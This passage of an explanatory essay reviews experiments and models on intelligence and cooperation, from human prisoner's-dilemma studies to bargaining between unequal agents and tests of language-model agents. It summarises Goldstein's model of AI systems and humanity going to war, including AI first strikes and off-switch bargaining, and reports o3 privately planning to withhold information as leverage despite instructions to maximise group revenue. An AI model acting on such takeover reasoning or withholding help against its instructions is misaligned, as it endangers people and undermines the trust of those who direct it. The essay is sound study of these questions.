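Always meeting in Easton's square also counts as cooperation, since Weston still does better than it would by choosing at random. Easton would lose by switching to turn-taking, so the switch is not a Pareto improvement. An intelligent Easton could have tried to keep its advantage, and the average results don't show how often people tried.

The second game adds a compromise to the battle of the sexes. Each player either insists on the outcome they prefer or gives way:

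| | Second player gives way | Second player insists |
|---|---|---|
| **First player insists** | 52, 12 | 10, 10 |
| **First player gives way** | 48, 48 | 12, 52 |

If both give way, they get 48 each, compared with an average of 32 if they take turns insisting. But a player whose partner gives way can gain 4 points by insisting. If someone who does this must give way in every later round, the compromise is an equilibrium when the chance of another round is at least

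(52 − 48)/(52 − 12) = 1/10.

Of the 104 people who played this game, high scorers reached the compromise more often than low scorers, and the gap grew over time as high scorers compromised more and low scorers less. Low scorers were more likely to end up with one player insisting and the other giving way, which gave the two players a smaller total. In this game, higher intelligence was associated with larger gains as well as a more equal division.

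Players broke the compromise about 7 per cent of the time after reaching it, and low scorers did so more often. Keeping to it meant giving up a small gain in the current round to protect a larger one later, as in the prisoner's dilemma. This result supports the goal-neglect explanation better than the original result does, because the researchers already had this explanation and chose the game to test it.

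The stag hunt has no such temptation. Two players get 48 points each if both hunt the stag. A player who hunts a hare gets 25 whatever the other does, while one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Both groups soon learned to hunt the stag and kept doing so. When a partner is hunting the stag, switching to the hare immediately loses a player 23 points, so players can see that it is a bad idea without thinking about future rounds.

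In the battle of the sexes, too, low scorers weren't significantly more likely to break a pattern of turn-taking once they had established it. The researchers may have missed a real but modest effect, though. The estimated effect of intelligence was about three fifths as large as in the prisoner's dilemma, and they had only 2,411 decisions to analyse, compared with 29,982. The evidence that intelligence helped people find the pattern is clearer.

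All these games were small and symmetrical, and every player could see both sets of payoffs. Proto and colleagues acknowledge that students could probably think of most of the useful strategies whatever their intelligence scores. They expect that more complicated games would be needed to show whether intelligent people also invent better strategies.

### Comparing colleges

Before this experiment, most of the evidence came from comparing different places. In *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, Jones (2008) gathered repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every 100 extra points in their university's average score on the SAT, a college admissions test. The result held when he analysed the data in several other ways.

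Jones's result also agrees with the later result from Warwick, where everyone in the high-scoring sessions had high-scoring partners. But Jones knew only the average score at each university, not the scores of the students who played. Students at selective universities may be richer, know more of their fellow students, or expect to meet them again in their careers, any of which could make them more cooperative. A university with a higher average score could have more cooperation even if its highest scorers cooperated less than its other students.

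Studies that tested the players themselves also found that more intelligent players cooperated more, though the link wasn't always strong. In a 1974 experiment with 150 rounds, Terhune found a correlation of 0.1 between a pair's average intelligence score and how often both cooperated, which was too weak to distinguish from chance. Segal and Hershberger (1999) had twins play 100 rounds against each other and found a correlation of 0.31. Twins have reasons to cooperate that strangers lack, so this result may be weak evidence of how intelligence affects cooperation between people who don't care about each other.

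### Games played once

When people play only once, and so have no later round in which to punish a defector, the findings conflict.

In *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009) tested about 1,000 trainee lorry drivers in the United States. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which one person moves first. That person can send $5 or nothing to a partner, who can then send back any amount up to $5. The experimenters double every transfer, so each person receives $10 if both send $5. Each trainee said what they would do in each role.

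About two thirds of the trainees were willing to send the $5, but on average they expected only half of the others to do so. Trainees with higher scores on a Raven test predicted this more accurately and were more likely to send the money themselves. People who sent $5 got back $7.46 on average, so the higher scorers may have sent it partly because they took sensible risks more readily and expected more in return. After Burks and colleagues allowed for risk-taking and expectations, the link between intelligence and sending money was weaker but still suggestive.

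The trainees' behaviour as second movers is harder to explain by self-interest. Second movers lose whatever money they send back, and there is no later round in which the partner could repay them. Even so, higher scorers sent back more than lower scorers to a partner who had sent $5, and less to one who had sent nothing. Burks and colleagues suggest that intelligent people may be better at learning norms of returning favours. If so, they might apply a habit that works well in repeated dealings to a game they play once.

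Kanazawa and Fontaine reported the opposite result in *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2013). They had 68 people, mostly students at the London School of Economics, play a prisoner's dilemma once, without meeting their partner or knowing the partner's choice. Fifty-three per cent of those who scored at or below the median on an intelligence test cooperated, compared with 37 per cent of those who scored above it. The odds of cooperating roughly halved with each 15-point rise in IQ.

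Kanazawa and Fontaine think that the human brain evolved when dealings were rarely anonymous, and that intelligent people more easily understand situations where nobody can find out what they did. In half of the trials, they showed a video of a man who seemed to be playing the same game. Cooperation was 56 per cent with the video and 35 per cent without it. The increase appeared to come from people with lower intelligence scores, as the theory predicts, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

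The study is so small that a gap like the one between 53 and 37 per cent could easily arise by chance, so it is weak evidence. The statistically significant result comes from an analysis of each person's exact score. When Kanazawa and Fontaine analysed the two halves separately, higher scores went with more defection only in the lower-scoring half. Some students may also have learned about the prisoner's dilemma in a lecture, whereas Proto and colleagues mostly excluded people who had studied game theory.

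Other results that Kanazawa and Fontaine cite are just as mixed. Han and colleagues (2012) found that more intelligent Chinese children were no more generous than their classmates in three standard games, but were more generous in a complex game where the players swapped roles. Millet and Dewitte (2007) found that people who gave more than their share to a group project were more intelligent than the others. But those who gave exactly their share scored slightly lower than those who gave less.

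The order of moves might explain some of the disagreement. The trainee drivers could base their response on what their partner had done, but the London students had to choose without knowing. If intelligence mainly helps people respond to others, it may increase cooperation in the first case but not the second. But the two studies also differed in their participants, payoffs and size, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. An experiment could test this by measuring people's intelligence and then randomly assigning them to one version of the game or the other.

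### Quick and slow decisions

Other studies test whether people cooperate more when they decide quickly. These studies vary how long people think, which is different from how well they can think.

In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) had people play a game in groups of four. Each person could keep some money or put it into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. A player got back only 50 pence of each pound they contributed, but the group as a whole gained a pound. People who had to decide within 10 seconds contributed more than people who had to wait at least that long. Rand and colleagues concluded that many people cooperate by habit, because it usually benefits them in daily life, and that reflection leads some of them to notice that they would earn more in this game by keeping their money.

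Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues later repeated one of these experiments at 21 laboratories (*Registered Replication Report*, 2017). People told to hurry contributed 0.4 percentage points less than people told to wait, which is practically no difference. In the original data, the hurried group had contributed 8.6 points more. About two thirds of the people told to hurry in the replication missed the deadline. When the researchers left out everyone who had broken the time rules, the hurried group appeared to contribute 10.4 points more.

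Leaving people out can create such a difference even if hurrying has no effect. Suppose half of all people answer quickly and give everything, while the rest answer slowly and give nothing. If only the quick ones meet the deadline, everyone left in the hurried group gives everything. The group told to wait still contains both kinds, so it gives half as much on average. Random assignment made the groups comparable, but removing people based on how fast they answered made them differ again. The comparison that included everyone is therefore the better guide, although we can't learn much from it about people who ignored the instruction to hurry.

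Proto and colleagues recorded how long players took to choose, without telling them to hurry or wait. In the prisoner's dilemma, players with high intelligence scores cooperated more quickly than they defected, while low scorers showed little difference. The high scorers had learned that cooperation worked, so by then cooperating was routine and defecting needed thought. Their speed does not show that intelligent people cooperate by instinct, because the two groups had cooperated equally often at first.

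### Would it be the same with different values?

According to the best evidence, intelligence helps people sustain cooperation when their partners can respond and betrayal loses more than it gains. But nearly all the players in these games were earning money for themselves, so they didn't have to work out what someone with unfamiliar values wanted.

The trainee drivers with higher scores were better at predicting what others would do, which should help in dealing with people who have different values. But they were predicting fellow trainees, who also wanted money. The top quarter of scorers also underestimated how much people would send to a partner who had sent them nothing. Burks and colleagues found that these scorers would themselves send less than others in that position, so they may have assumed too readily that others were like them.

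The results for repeated games may carry over to agents with different values better than those for games played once, because fear of punishment doesn't depend on caring about the partner. In a game played once, a second mover who returns money at his own expense presumably cares about his partner or about fairness.

Researchers could test this by paying the players' winnings to causes they chose. Suppose one player supports a bird sanctuary and the other a chess club, and neither cares about the other's cause. If each values money for their own cause in the same way the students valued money for themselves, the required chance of another round is still 8 per cent.

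If the players support rival political campaigns, each loses something when the other earns money. Suppose every point for the other side counts as a loss of k points. The required chance of another round then becomes

δ ≥ (2 + 36k)/(25 + 13k).

When k is one half, this is about 63 per cent. When k is two thirds, it is about 77 per cent. That is more than the 75 per cent in the Warwick experiment, so a threat to defect for ever would no longer be enough to sustain cooperation. When k is 1, each player loses as much from the other's earnings as it gains from its own. Mutual cooperation is then worth no more to either player than mutual defection, so even the most intelligent players would gain nothing by cooperating.

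## What happens when one side is much more intelligent?

In the Warwick experiment, each player could hurt a partner as much as the partner could hurt them. Few dealings outside a laboratory are so even. The sister with the better lawyer expects to do well in court, so she will turn down any settlement that gives her less than she expects to get there. Similarly, an agent far more capable than its partner may need the partner very little.

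### Dividing 100 units

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash looked for a rule to predict how two rational parties divide a gain. He wanted it to meet four conditions. The parties should leave no mutual gain unused, and parties in identical positions should get the same. The result should not depend on the scale used to measure either party's utility, and it should not change if we remove options the parties would not have chosen anyway. Only the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains in utility, meets all four. If we multiply one party's utilities by 100, every product becomes 100 times as large, so the same outcome still has the largest product. This avoids the difficulty Oesterheld had in choosing a scale when he added utilities together.

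Suppose two agents divide 100 units, value every unit equally, and would get a and b without a deal. A deal then adds s = 100 − a − b. If the first agent gains g from it, the second gains s − g. The product of their gains, g(s − g), is largest when g is half of s, so each gets what it would have had without a deal plus half of what the deal adds. Miklánek calls this the split-the-difference rule in the lecture slides *Game Theory*.

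| | Without a deal | Added by the deal | With the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither can get anything alone** | 0, 0 | 100 | 50, 50 |
| **The stronger can get much more alone** | 70, 10 | 20 | 80, 20 |
| **The stronger can take nearly everything** | 99, 0 | 1 | 99.5, 0.5 |

All three bargains are efficient, and each gives both agents the same gain. But in the last one the weaker agent ends up with half a unit out of 100, so two very unequal agents can cooperate perfectly and still leave one of them with almost nothing.

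The effect of greater intelligence on the weaker side depends on how the stronger side uses it. In the second row's case, the split becomes 85 and 15 if the stronger agent learns either to get 80 units alone instead of 70 or to destroy the 10 units that the weaker could get alone. But if it instead finds a way to make their cooperation worth 140 units rather than 100, it gets 100 and the weaker gets 40, twice as much as before.

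A difference in values can protect the weaker side. Suppose the sisters' land has 50 acres of dry ground and 50 of marsh, and the wheat-grower has become strong enough to seize all of it, but fighting would hurt her as much as losing one dry acre. If she values an acre of marsh at a tenth of a dry acre, seizing everything is worth 50 + 5 − 1 = 54 dry acres to her, and Nash's rule leaves her sister 5 acres of marsh. If she values it at only a hundredth, seizing everything is worth 49.5, less than the 50 she gets by keeping the dry ground and avoiding a fight, and Nash's rule gives her sister the entire marsh. This protection lasts only while the wheat-grower has little use for marsh, and a more intelligent wheat-grower may work out how to drain it.

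### Trading or taking

Economists have a well-known reason to expect the strong to trade with the weak. David Ricardo set it out for nations in 1817. Suppose two agents have very different goals, but both need machine parts and cans of fuel to pursue them. In an hour, the stronger agent can make 100 parts or 100 cans, while the weaker can make 1 part or 4 cans. The stronger agent is better at making both, but it gives up one part for each can it makes, while the weaker gives up only a quarter of a part. The weaker agent therefore has a comparative advantage in fuel. If it spends an hour making 4 cans and sells them to the stronger agent for 2 parts, it gets twice as many parts as it could have made in that time. The stronger agent also gains 2 parts, because it would have given up 4 to make the cans itself.

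This works however large the gap in ability, provided the agents differ in what they are relatively good at. They needn't like each other or share any final goal. But the gain to the stronger agent may be tiny. It saves 2 parts for each hour the weaker agent works, which is worth 1.2 minutes of its own time. If checking the fuel and arranging delivery take longer than that, the stronger agent will make its own fuel.

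The argument also doesn't show that the weaker agent can get enough from trade to survive. The stronger agent will never trade more parts for fuel than it would give up by making the fuel itself, which is 4 parts for 4 cans. If it invents a method that doubles its output of fuel but not of parts, the most it will trade for 4 cans falls to 2 parts. A weaker agent that needs 3 parts an hour to survive could have bargained for them before the invention, but not afterwards.

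The more serious objection is that the stronger agent may gain more by taking the weaker agent's resources than by trading with it. Suppose the weaker agent's land and power supply would let the stronger make another 20 parts an hour. The stronger would then gain 18 parts an hour more by taking them than by trading. If it lost 900 parts in the fight, it would make up the loss in 50 hours. Ricardo's argument depends on each side keeping what it owns. It shows that they should trade under that condition, but it doesn't give the stronger a reason to respect the weaker's property.

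Trade can still be better than conquest for the stronger agent if fighting would cause it heavy losses, if the weaker agent has skills that can't be seized, or if other agents would punish the theft. A wider gap in intelligence tends to weaken at least the first of these reasons to trade. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, says that losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power grows, until strategic models no longer apply, just as they don't apply to people who step on ant-hills. He therefore limits his analysis to AI systems that are roughly as powerful as humanity and have goals that conflict with ours.

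### When the gap is growing

When two sides have comparable power, the danger may come from how the balance of power will change. Goldstein starts from Fearon's model, in which both sides prefer some peaceful division to war. He then supposes that they bargain twice and that one side becomes much stronger in between.

Suppose humans and AI systems have 100 units to divide this year and another 100 next year. A war would destroy a fifth of whatever is still undivided, and the winner would take the rest. Humans would have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but only a 10 per cent chance next year.

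If humans attack now, they can expect 0.9 × 160 = 144 units. If humans wait, the AI systems could expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 units from a war next year, so the AI systems would settle for no less, leaving humans at most 28. Even if the AI systems gave up all 100 units this year, humans would get at most 128 by keeping the peace, so humans attack. Yet both sides would do better if humans got 150 units over the two years and the AI systems got 50, because the AI systems can expect only 16 from the war. For humans to get 150, the AI systems would have to promise them 50 units next year, and by then the AI systems would have no reason to keep the promise.

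Humans attack in this case because they foresee what will happen, not because either side misjudges anything or has private information. Less far-sighted humans might have stayed at peace. The AI systems may also foresee the attack, which gives them a reason to strike first. Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a case of a state acting to prevent such a shift in power.

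A peaceful deal would be possible if the shift were smaller and the humans' chance of winning fell only to 50 per cent, because they could then get up to 60 units next year, or 160 in all. Goldstein cites later work in which Fearon found that rational agents may still be able to reach a deal when the shift is gradual, but worries that AI capabilities won't grow gradually. Developers can expect more data and computing power to improve their systems, but some abilities have appeared suddenly as systems grew, and systems that help to design their successors could speed up progress further.

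Some compromises would shift the balance of power. If humans let AI systems improve themselves a little, the systems become stronger. If the systems accept an off-switch, they become weaker, and humans could use that advantage to demand more. Goldstein proposes a cap on increases in AI capabilities, among other measures. He also notes that a rising power may be less inclined to overturn an arrangement if it benefits from trade, so comparative advantage could help keep the peace, though it can't guarantee it.

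The conclusion depends on the rising side being unable to make a binding promise. If AI systems could build a successor that was certain to hand over 50 units next year, humans would have no reason to attack in this example. The argument is also stronger if humans and AI systems form two camps, but AI systems with different values might not side with one another, and some might prefer an alliance with people. Goldstein replies that AI systems wouldn't need a government of their own to fight, since loosely organised groups fight civil wars.

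### Extortion and generosity

A player can also exploit a partner without being any stronger. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) proved that one player can impose an unfair division on the other when the game is repeated indefinitely, even though both can always defect.

They derive most of their results for any prisoner's dilemma, and illustrate them with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose Rose plays this game against Bill, and her choice depends only on what happened in the previous round:

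| Previous round | Chance that Rose cooperates |
|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 11/13 (85%) |
| **Rose cooperated, Bill defected** | 1/2 (50%) |
| **Rose defected, Bill cooperated** | 7/26 (27%) |
| **Both defected** | 0 |

Whatever Bill does, Rose's average gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 will be three times his. If he always defects, they soon get stuck in mutual defection with 1 each. If he always cooperates, Rose cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. She gets (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 3.73 a round and he gets 7 × 3/11 = 1.91. That is the most he can get, so if he only tries to maximize his own score, he will end up always cooperating even though Rose regularly defects.

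A longer memory won't help Bill. Press and Dyson prove that if Rose remembers only one round, he can do just as well by remembering one round as by remembering a thousand. Being better at finding the highest-scoring reply won't help him either, because it only leads him to full cooperation sooner. But a theory of mind can help him, by which they mean the ability to see that Rose has a strategy of her own and might change it. Bill can then refuse to cooperate until she offers better terms. Refusing loses him 0.91 a round but loses her 2.73. The game has become an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with less.

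His refusal works only if Rose is still paying attention. If she has fixed her strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch", he can only hurt himself. Her score is also limited, because Bill needs some reason to cooperate. However large a multiple of his gain she demands, she can't score more than 4.33, and as her score approaches that figure his falls towards 1. If both players know about these strategies, each can fix the other's score anywhere between 1 and 3 but can't fix their own, so they may agree to give each other 3.

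Extortioners do well against a partner who adapts to them, but badly against each other. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) studied populations in which players copy whoever scores well. They compared extortion with generous strategies. When a player uses a generous strategy, either both players get the full payoff from mutual cooperation or the generous player gets less than the partner. Generous players punish defection, but only mildly.

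Take the payoffs they used in their simulations, where cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the partner 3, so mutual cooperation is worth 2 each and mutual defection nothing. Suppose extortioners make sure that they get three times as much as their partners. When a partner's defection pulls scores below 2, generous players make sure that the partner loses 60 per cent as much as they do. The two rules together determine the average scores:

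| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner's score** | 0 | 1 |
| **Generous player's score** | 0.33 | 2 |

An extortioner gets more than any generous player it meets, so it comes out ahead when there are only two players, one of each type. But in a population of 50 extortioners and 50 generous players, the extortioners average about 0.51 and the generous players about 1.16. Even a single generous player among 99 extortioners does better than they do, because extortioners get nothing from one another.

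Stewart and Plotkin simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players, each starting with an extortionate strategy. On average, the populations moved to generous strategies. When players could adopt any strategy that depends on the previous round, all but very small populations spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as chance would predict. But a strategy can be too generous. In a population of 100, a generous strategy of this type can resist every rival only if a defecting partner loses at least 51 per cent as much as the generous player does.

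This is reassuring for populations in which everyone can meet and copy everyone else, but less so for two groups that stay separate, as people and AI systems might. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) describes games between members of two populations that evolve at different speeds. The slower population can come to extort the faster one, because the faster one adapts to the extortioners before they adapt to it. A more intelligent group could therefore become the victim if its intelligence only made it adapt faster. If it also understood what was happening, it might refuse to adapt.

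### Mixing people with different test scores

Researchers chose the strategies in these models. To find out how people of unequal ability treat each other, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, who also ran the 2019 Warwick experiment, ran a new one at the University of Heidelberg (*Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, 2022). They gave 214 people a Raven test and had them play the same prisoner's dilemma, again with a 75 per cent chance of another round. In the separated sessions, 54 high scorers played only with each other, and so did 54 low scorers. The other 106 people played in mixed sessions. The researchers didn't tell anyone how they had formed the groups.

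The separated sessions differed from the average of the mixed ones as follows:

| | Cooperation | Points per round |
|---|---|---|
| **High scorers, first 20 games** | 10 percentage points higher | 2.5 more |
| **High scorers, later games** | 7 percentage points higher | 1.7 more |
| **Low scorers, first 20 games** | 22 percentage points lower | 5.6 fewer |
| **Low scorers, later games** | 22 percentage points lower | 5.7 fewer |

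The high scorers' advantage in the later games was not statistically significant. Overall, people cooperated more and earned more when the researchers mixed high and low scorers. Low scorers gained more from mixing than high scorers lost, but high scorers who could choose their partners would still have had a reason to play only with each other.

Low scorers in mixed sessions seem to have learned to cooperate from their partners. In the first round, people in mixed and separated sessions behaved alike. But players became more likely to open with cooperation after playing with partners who had opened that way, and low scorers met such partners more often in mixed sessions.

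High scorers also played more harshly in mixed sessions. After a partner defected, they were less likely to cooperate than high scorers who played only with each other. Low scorers responded to defection similarly in both settings. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model based on slips, which low scorers make more often. In the model, slips interrupt cooperation and make it less profitable, so players move towards harsher strategies, the harshest of which is to defect every time. The estimates from the experiment fit this pattern.

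Players became more forgiving in earlier experiments where a computer, not the partner, caused mistakes by changing some moves at random. Proto and colleagues suggest that players may see no point in punishing a mistake if the punishment can't make the partner more careful. A capable agent's harshness might therefore depend on whether it thinks its partner could do better.

The gap in ability was modest. The low scorers' estimated IQs ran from 76 to 106 and the high scorers' from 102 to 127, so the groups overlapped. Everyone also faced the same payoffs, and low and high scorers could punish each other equally severely. The experiment shows what happens when one player understands the game better, but not when one can take 99 units out of 100 without a deal.

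### When players know who scored higher

Players in the mixed sessions didn't know that their partners' scores differed from their own. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when players can compare scores. In the study, 430 people in Heidelberg and Frankfurt took the Raven test and then played one of three repeated games. In about half the sessions, players saw their own score and their partner's approximate score. In the other sessions, that part of the screen was blank.

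In the prisoner's dilemma, which 100 people played, disclosing the two players' scores reduced cooperation in the opening round of each game by about 12 percentage points. The drop was larger when the scores were further apart. Players who knew they had the higher score became less willing to cooperate in that round, while the evidence on those with the lower score was mixed. This distrust reduced the lower scorers' earnings in opening rounds by about 2.3 points, while the higher scorers' earnings hardly changed.

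The distrust may have been partly unnecessary, since people usually learn to cooperate with these payoffs if they don't know each other's scores. Here too, more information left players worse off, although the information was about their partners' ability, not about what those partners would choose.

Another 170 people played the battle of the sexes with Easton and Weston's payoffs, 48 and 25. When players knew they had the higher score, they insisted on their preferred outcome about 6 percentage points more often, but they didn't get it more often. Instead, the pairs coordinated less, by about 6 points in the first half of the session, and on average lost part of the gain from coordinating. Lower scorers got their preferred outcome less often, and players took turns less.

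The result was different when the researchers cut the smaller payoff from 25 to 12. Among the 160 people who played this version, disclosure had no clear effect on how often pairs coordinated. If anything, higher scorers gave way more often, though that change was not statistically significant. Lower scorers reached their preferred outcome about 5 percentage points more often and earned more.

Lambrecht and colleagues suspect that lower scorers were less willing to give way when they lost more points by doing so, and that higher scorers expected this. The payoffs make the idea plausible. Players who take turns earn an average of 36.5 points a round in the first version and 30 in the second. A player who always gives way earns 11.5 fewer points a round in the first version and 18 fewer in the second. A demand that leaves the weaker side with too little gives it a reason to resist, much as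 Bill has more reason to refuse when Rose's terms get worse. This holds only if the weaker side can still leave the stronger side worse off by refusing, as every player in the experiment could.

In both versions, players' strategies differed less between the two conditions in the second half of the session, when they had seen how partners behaved. Before that, a lower scorer facing the payoffs of 48 and 25 would have done better by hiding the score or seeming cleverer than it suggested.

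## Do more capable language models cooperate more?

Researchers can measure people's intelligence but can hardly change it, so they can't observe how the same person would act with more of it. Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write and follow instructions, are easier to experiment on. A researcher can replace a weak model with a strong one, assign it a goal, erase its memory and run the same game hundreds of times. Many models also write out their reasoning before they choose a move, although that reasoning may not be what produced the choice.

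The results can still be hard to interpret, partly because the wording of the instructions can change how a model plays. *FAIRGAME* (2025) describes a framework that runs models through standard games, and according to *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), its outcomes depended on the model, the language of the instructions and the personality they assigned. Models were probably also trained on many textbook discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, so they may repeat a familiar answer without working out the payoffs. Many experiments pair a model only with copies of itself, which may easily predict each other's moves. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* cites earlier work in which repeating the game did less to sustain cooperation when the other players differed.

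A model can also cooperate often without responding to the reasons for cooperating. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares games against a fixed partner with games in which partners keep changing, which gives a betrayed player less chance to retaliate. People cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with fixed partners and 28.5 per cent with changing ones. Most of the models showed no such drop. Qwen cooperated in every round with both, Gemma's rate fell only from 93 to 88 per cent, and Phi's rose from 28 to 50 per cent. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that people usually cooperate 20 to 50 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, while every model it tested either cooperated far more often than that or did not cooperate at all.

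### Sharing information at no cost

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut removed almost every reason not to cooperate. They divided 100 pieces of information among ten agents, all copies of one model, which then played for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces. A public directory listed who held what. On its turn, an agent could ask others for pieces, send pieces it held, and submit any completed task.

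An agent kept a copy of any piece it sent and earned revenue only from its own tasks, so helping another agent neither raised nor lowered its own earnings. But the researchers told every agent to maximise the whole group's revenue and to cooperate with the others. The best policy for an agent was simply to ask for everything it needed, send whatever others asked for, and submit each task as soon as it was complete. An agent following this policy asks in one round and submits in the next, so it finishes two tasks every two rounds. Ten such agents should complete about 200 tasks, and a program that followed the policy completed 204.

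Yadav and colleagues ran each of eight models five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 per cent of the program's total, OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50 per cent, and o3, a stronger model, reached only 17 per cent. The researchers measured general capability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The correlation between these ratings and performance was 0.16, which was not statistically significant.

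Eight models are too few to tell whether capability and cooperation are related. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. But the comparison between o3 and o3-mini shows that a stronger model can do much worse at an easy cooperative task.

A group could do badly because its members wouldn't help or because they were bad at asking for information and submitting tasks. To separate these problems, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system asked for every missing piece, leaving the agents to decide whether to send it. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, leaving the agents to ask and submit. The figures below are percentages of the total that the program achieved:

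| | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| **o3-mini** | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| **o3** | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 6 | 30 | 14 |

When the system supplied the answers, o3 did almost as well as the program, which shows that o3 could ask for information and submit its tasks. But when o3 only had to send what others asked for, the group completed very little. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, usually sent information but was poor at getting and using it.

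The agents' private notes support this interpretation of o3. About 39 per cent of o3's notes contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the agents had nothing to bargain over. GPT-5-mini also proposed trades.

The interpretation fits o3-mini less well. In the ordinary game it answered 95 per cent of the requests it received, but its total fell from 50 to 17 per cent when the system made the requests. An unwilling agent would presumably have ignored other agents' requests too. The automated requests may have confused o3-mini or come in a form it handled badly, so a low score in this condition doesn't always mean that a model was unwilling to help.

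The researchers then tried paying agents $1,000 for each piece of information they sent, a tenth of what they earned for completing a task. This raised o3's output from 17 to about 49 per cent of the program's total and GPT-5-mini's from 39 to about 67 per cent, but hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A small payment can make a large difference to an agent that otherwise has nothing to gain by helping. The payment may also work partly as an instruction, because agents can infer from it that the designers want them to send information.

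Spelling out the best policy also helped. It raised GPT-5-mini to about 77 per cent, more than the payment did, even though this model had seemed unwilling to cooperate. It had evidently not inferred from the instruction to maximise group revenue that it should answer requests. Hiding the other agents' revenues and some other information raised o3-mini's output by 29 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15 per cent, perhaps because Sonnet had been using the information to coordinate.

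The experiment can show that capability is not enough for cooperation, even among agents that have the same instructions and lose nothing by helping. Because these agents had no conflict to settle, it can't show how agents would compromise between different values. A model's score might not predict how well it would cooperate with agents that have different goals. Haggling wastes time when agents lose nothing by sharing information, but it may be useful in a real trade. A model that sends whatever others request does well among agents with a shared goal, but an agent with opposing goals might exploit it.

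### When helping has a cost

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game, which gave each copy a reason not to help the others. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the agents sharing it. If all seven shared one pot, an agent got back about 0.23 tokens for each token it put in, while the group as a whole made a net gain of 0.6 tokens.

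Before contributing, each agent chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. An agent could spend one token to give another agent one token or to take three away. The instructions didn't mention a goal or say how the agents ought to behave. The researchers compared ordinary models with "reasoning" models, which train to work through a problem at length before answering. They ran one of these, o3-mini, at three levels of reasoning effort:

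| | Average contribution (out of 20) | Free-riders | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
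| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

Free-riders here are agents that contributed five tokens or fewer. Every reasoning model contributed less than every ordinary one. In the human experiment that inspired the design, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average.

But o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning itself makes models selfish. Its payoffs fell, however, and at high effort it earned 37.0 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Punishment could explain this, because each token spent on it also destroys three of the target's tokens. Contributions alone are therefore a poor measure of whether a group cooperates well.

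The August 2026 benchmark also found that, among its eleven models, those that spent more on punishment tended to have larger falls in contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.84. The correlation doesn't show which came first, since falling contributions may provoke punishment.

The reasoning models in the public goods study all came from OpenAI, while the ordinary ones came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. OpenAI's two ordinary models contributed more than its reasoning models, so the company alone can't explain the gap. But the models differed in their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

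### Does the developer matter more than capability?

A much larger study, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. In ten of the games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games, individual gain conflicted with the good of the group. Average cooperation in these ten ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

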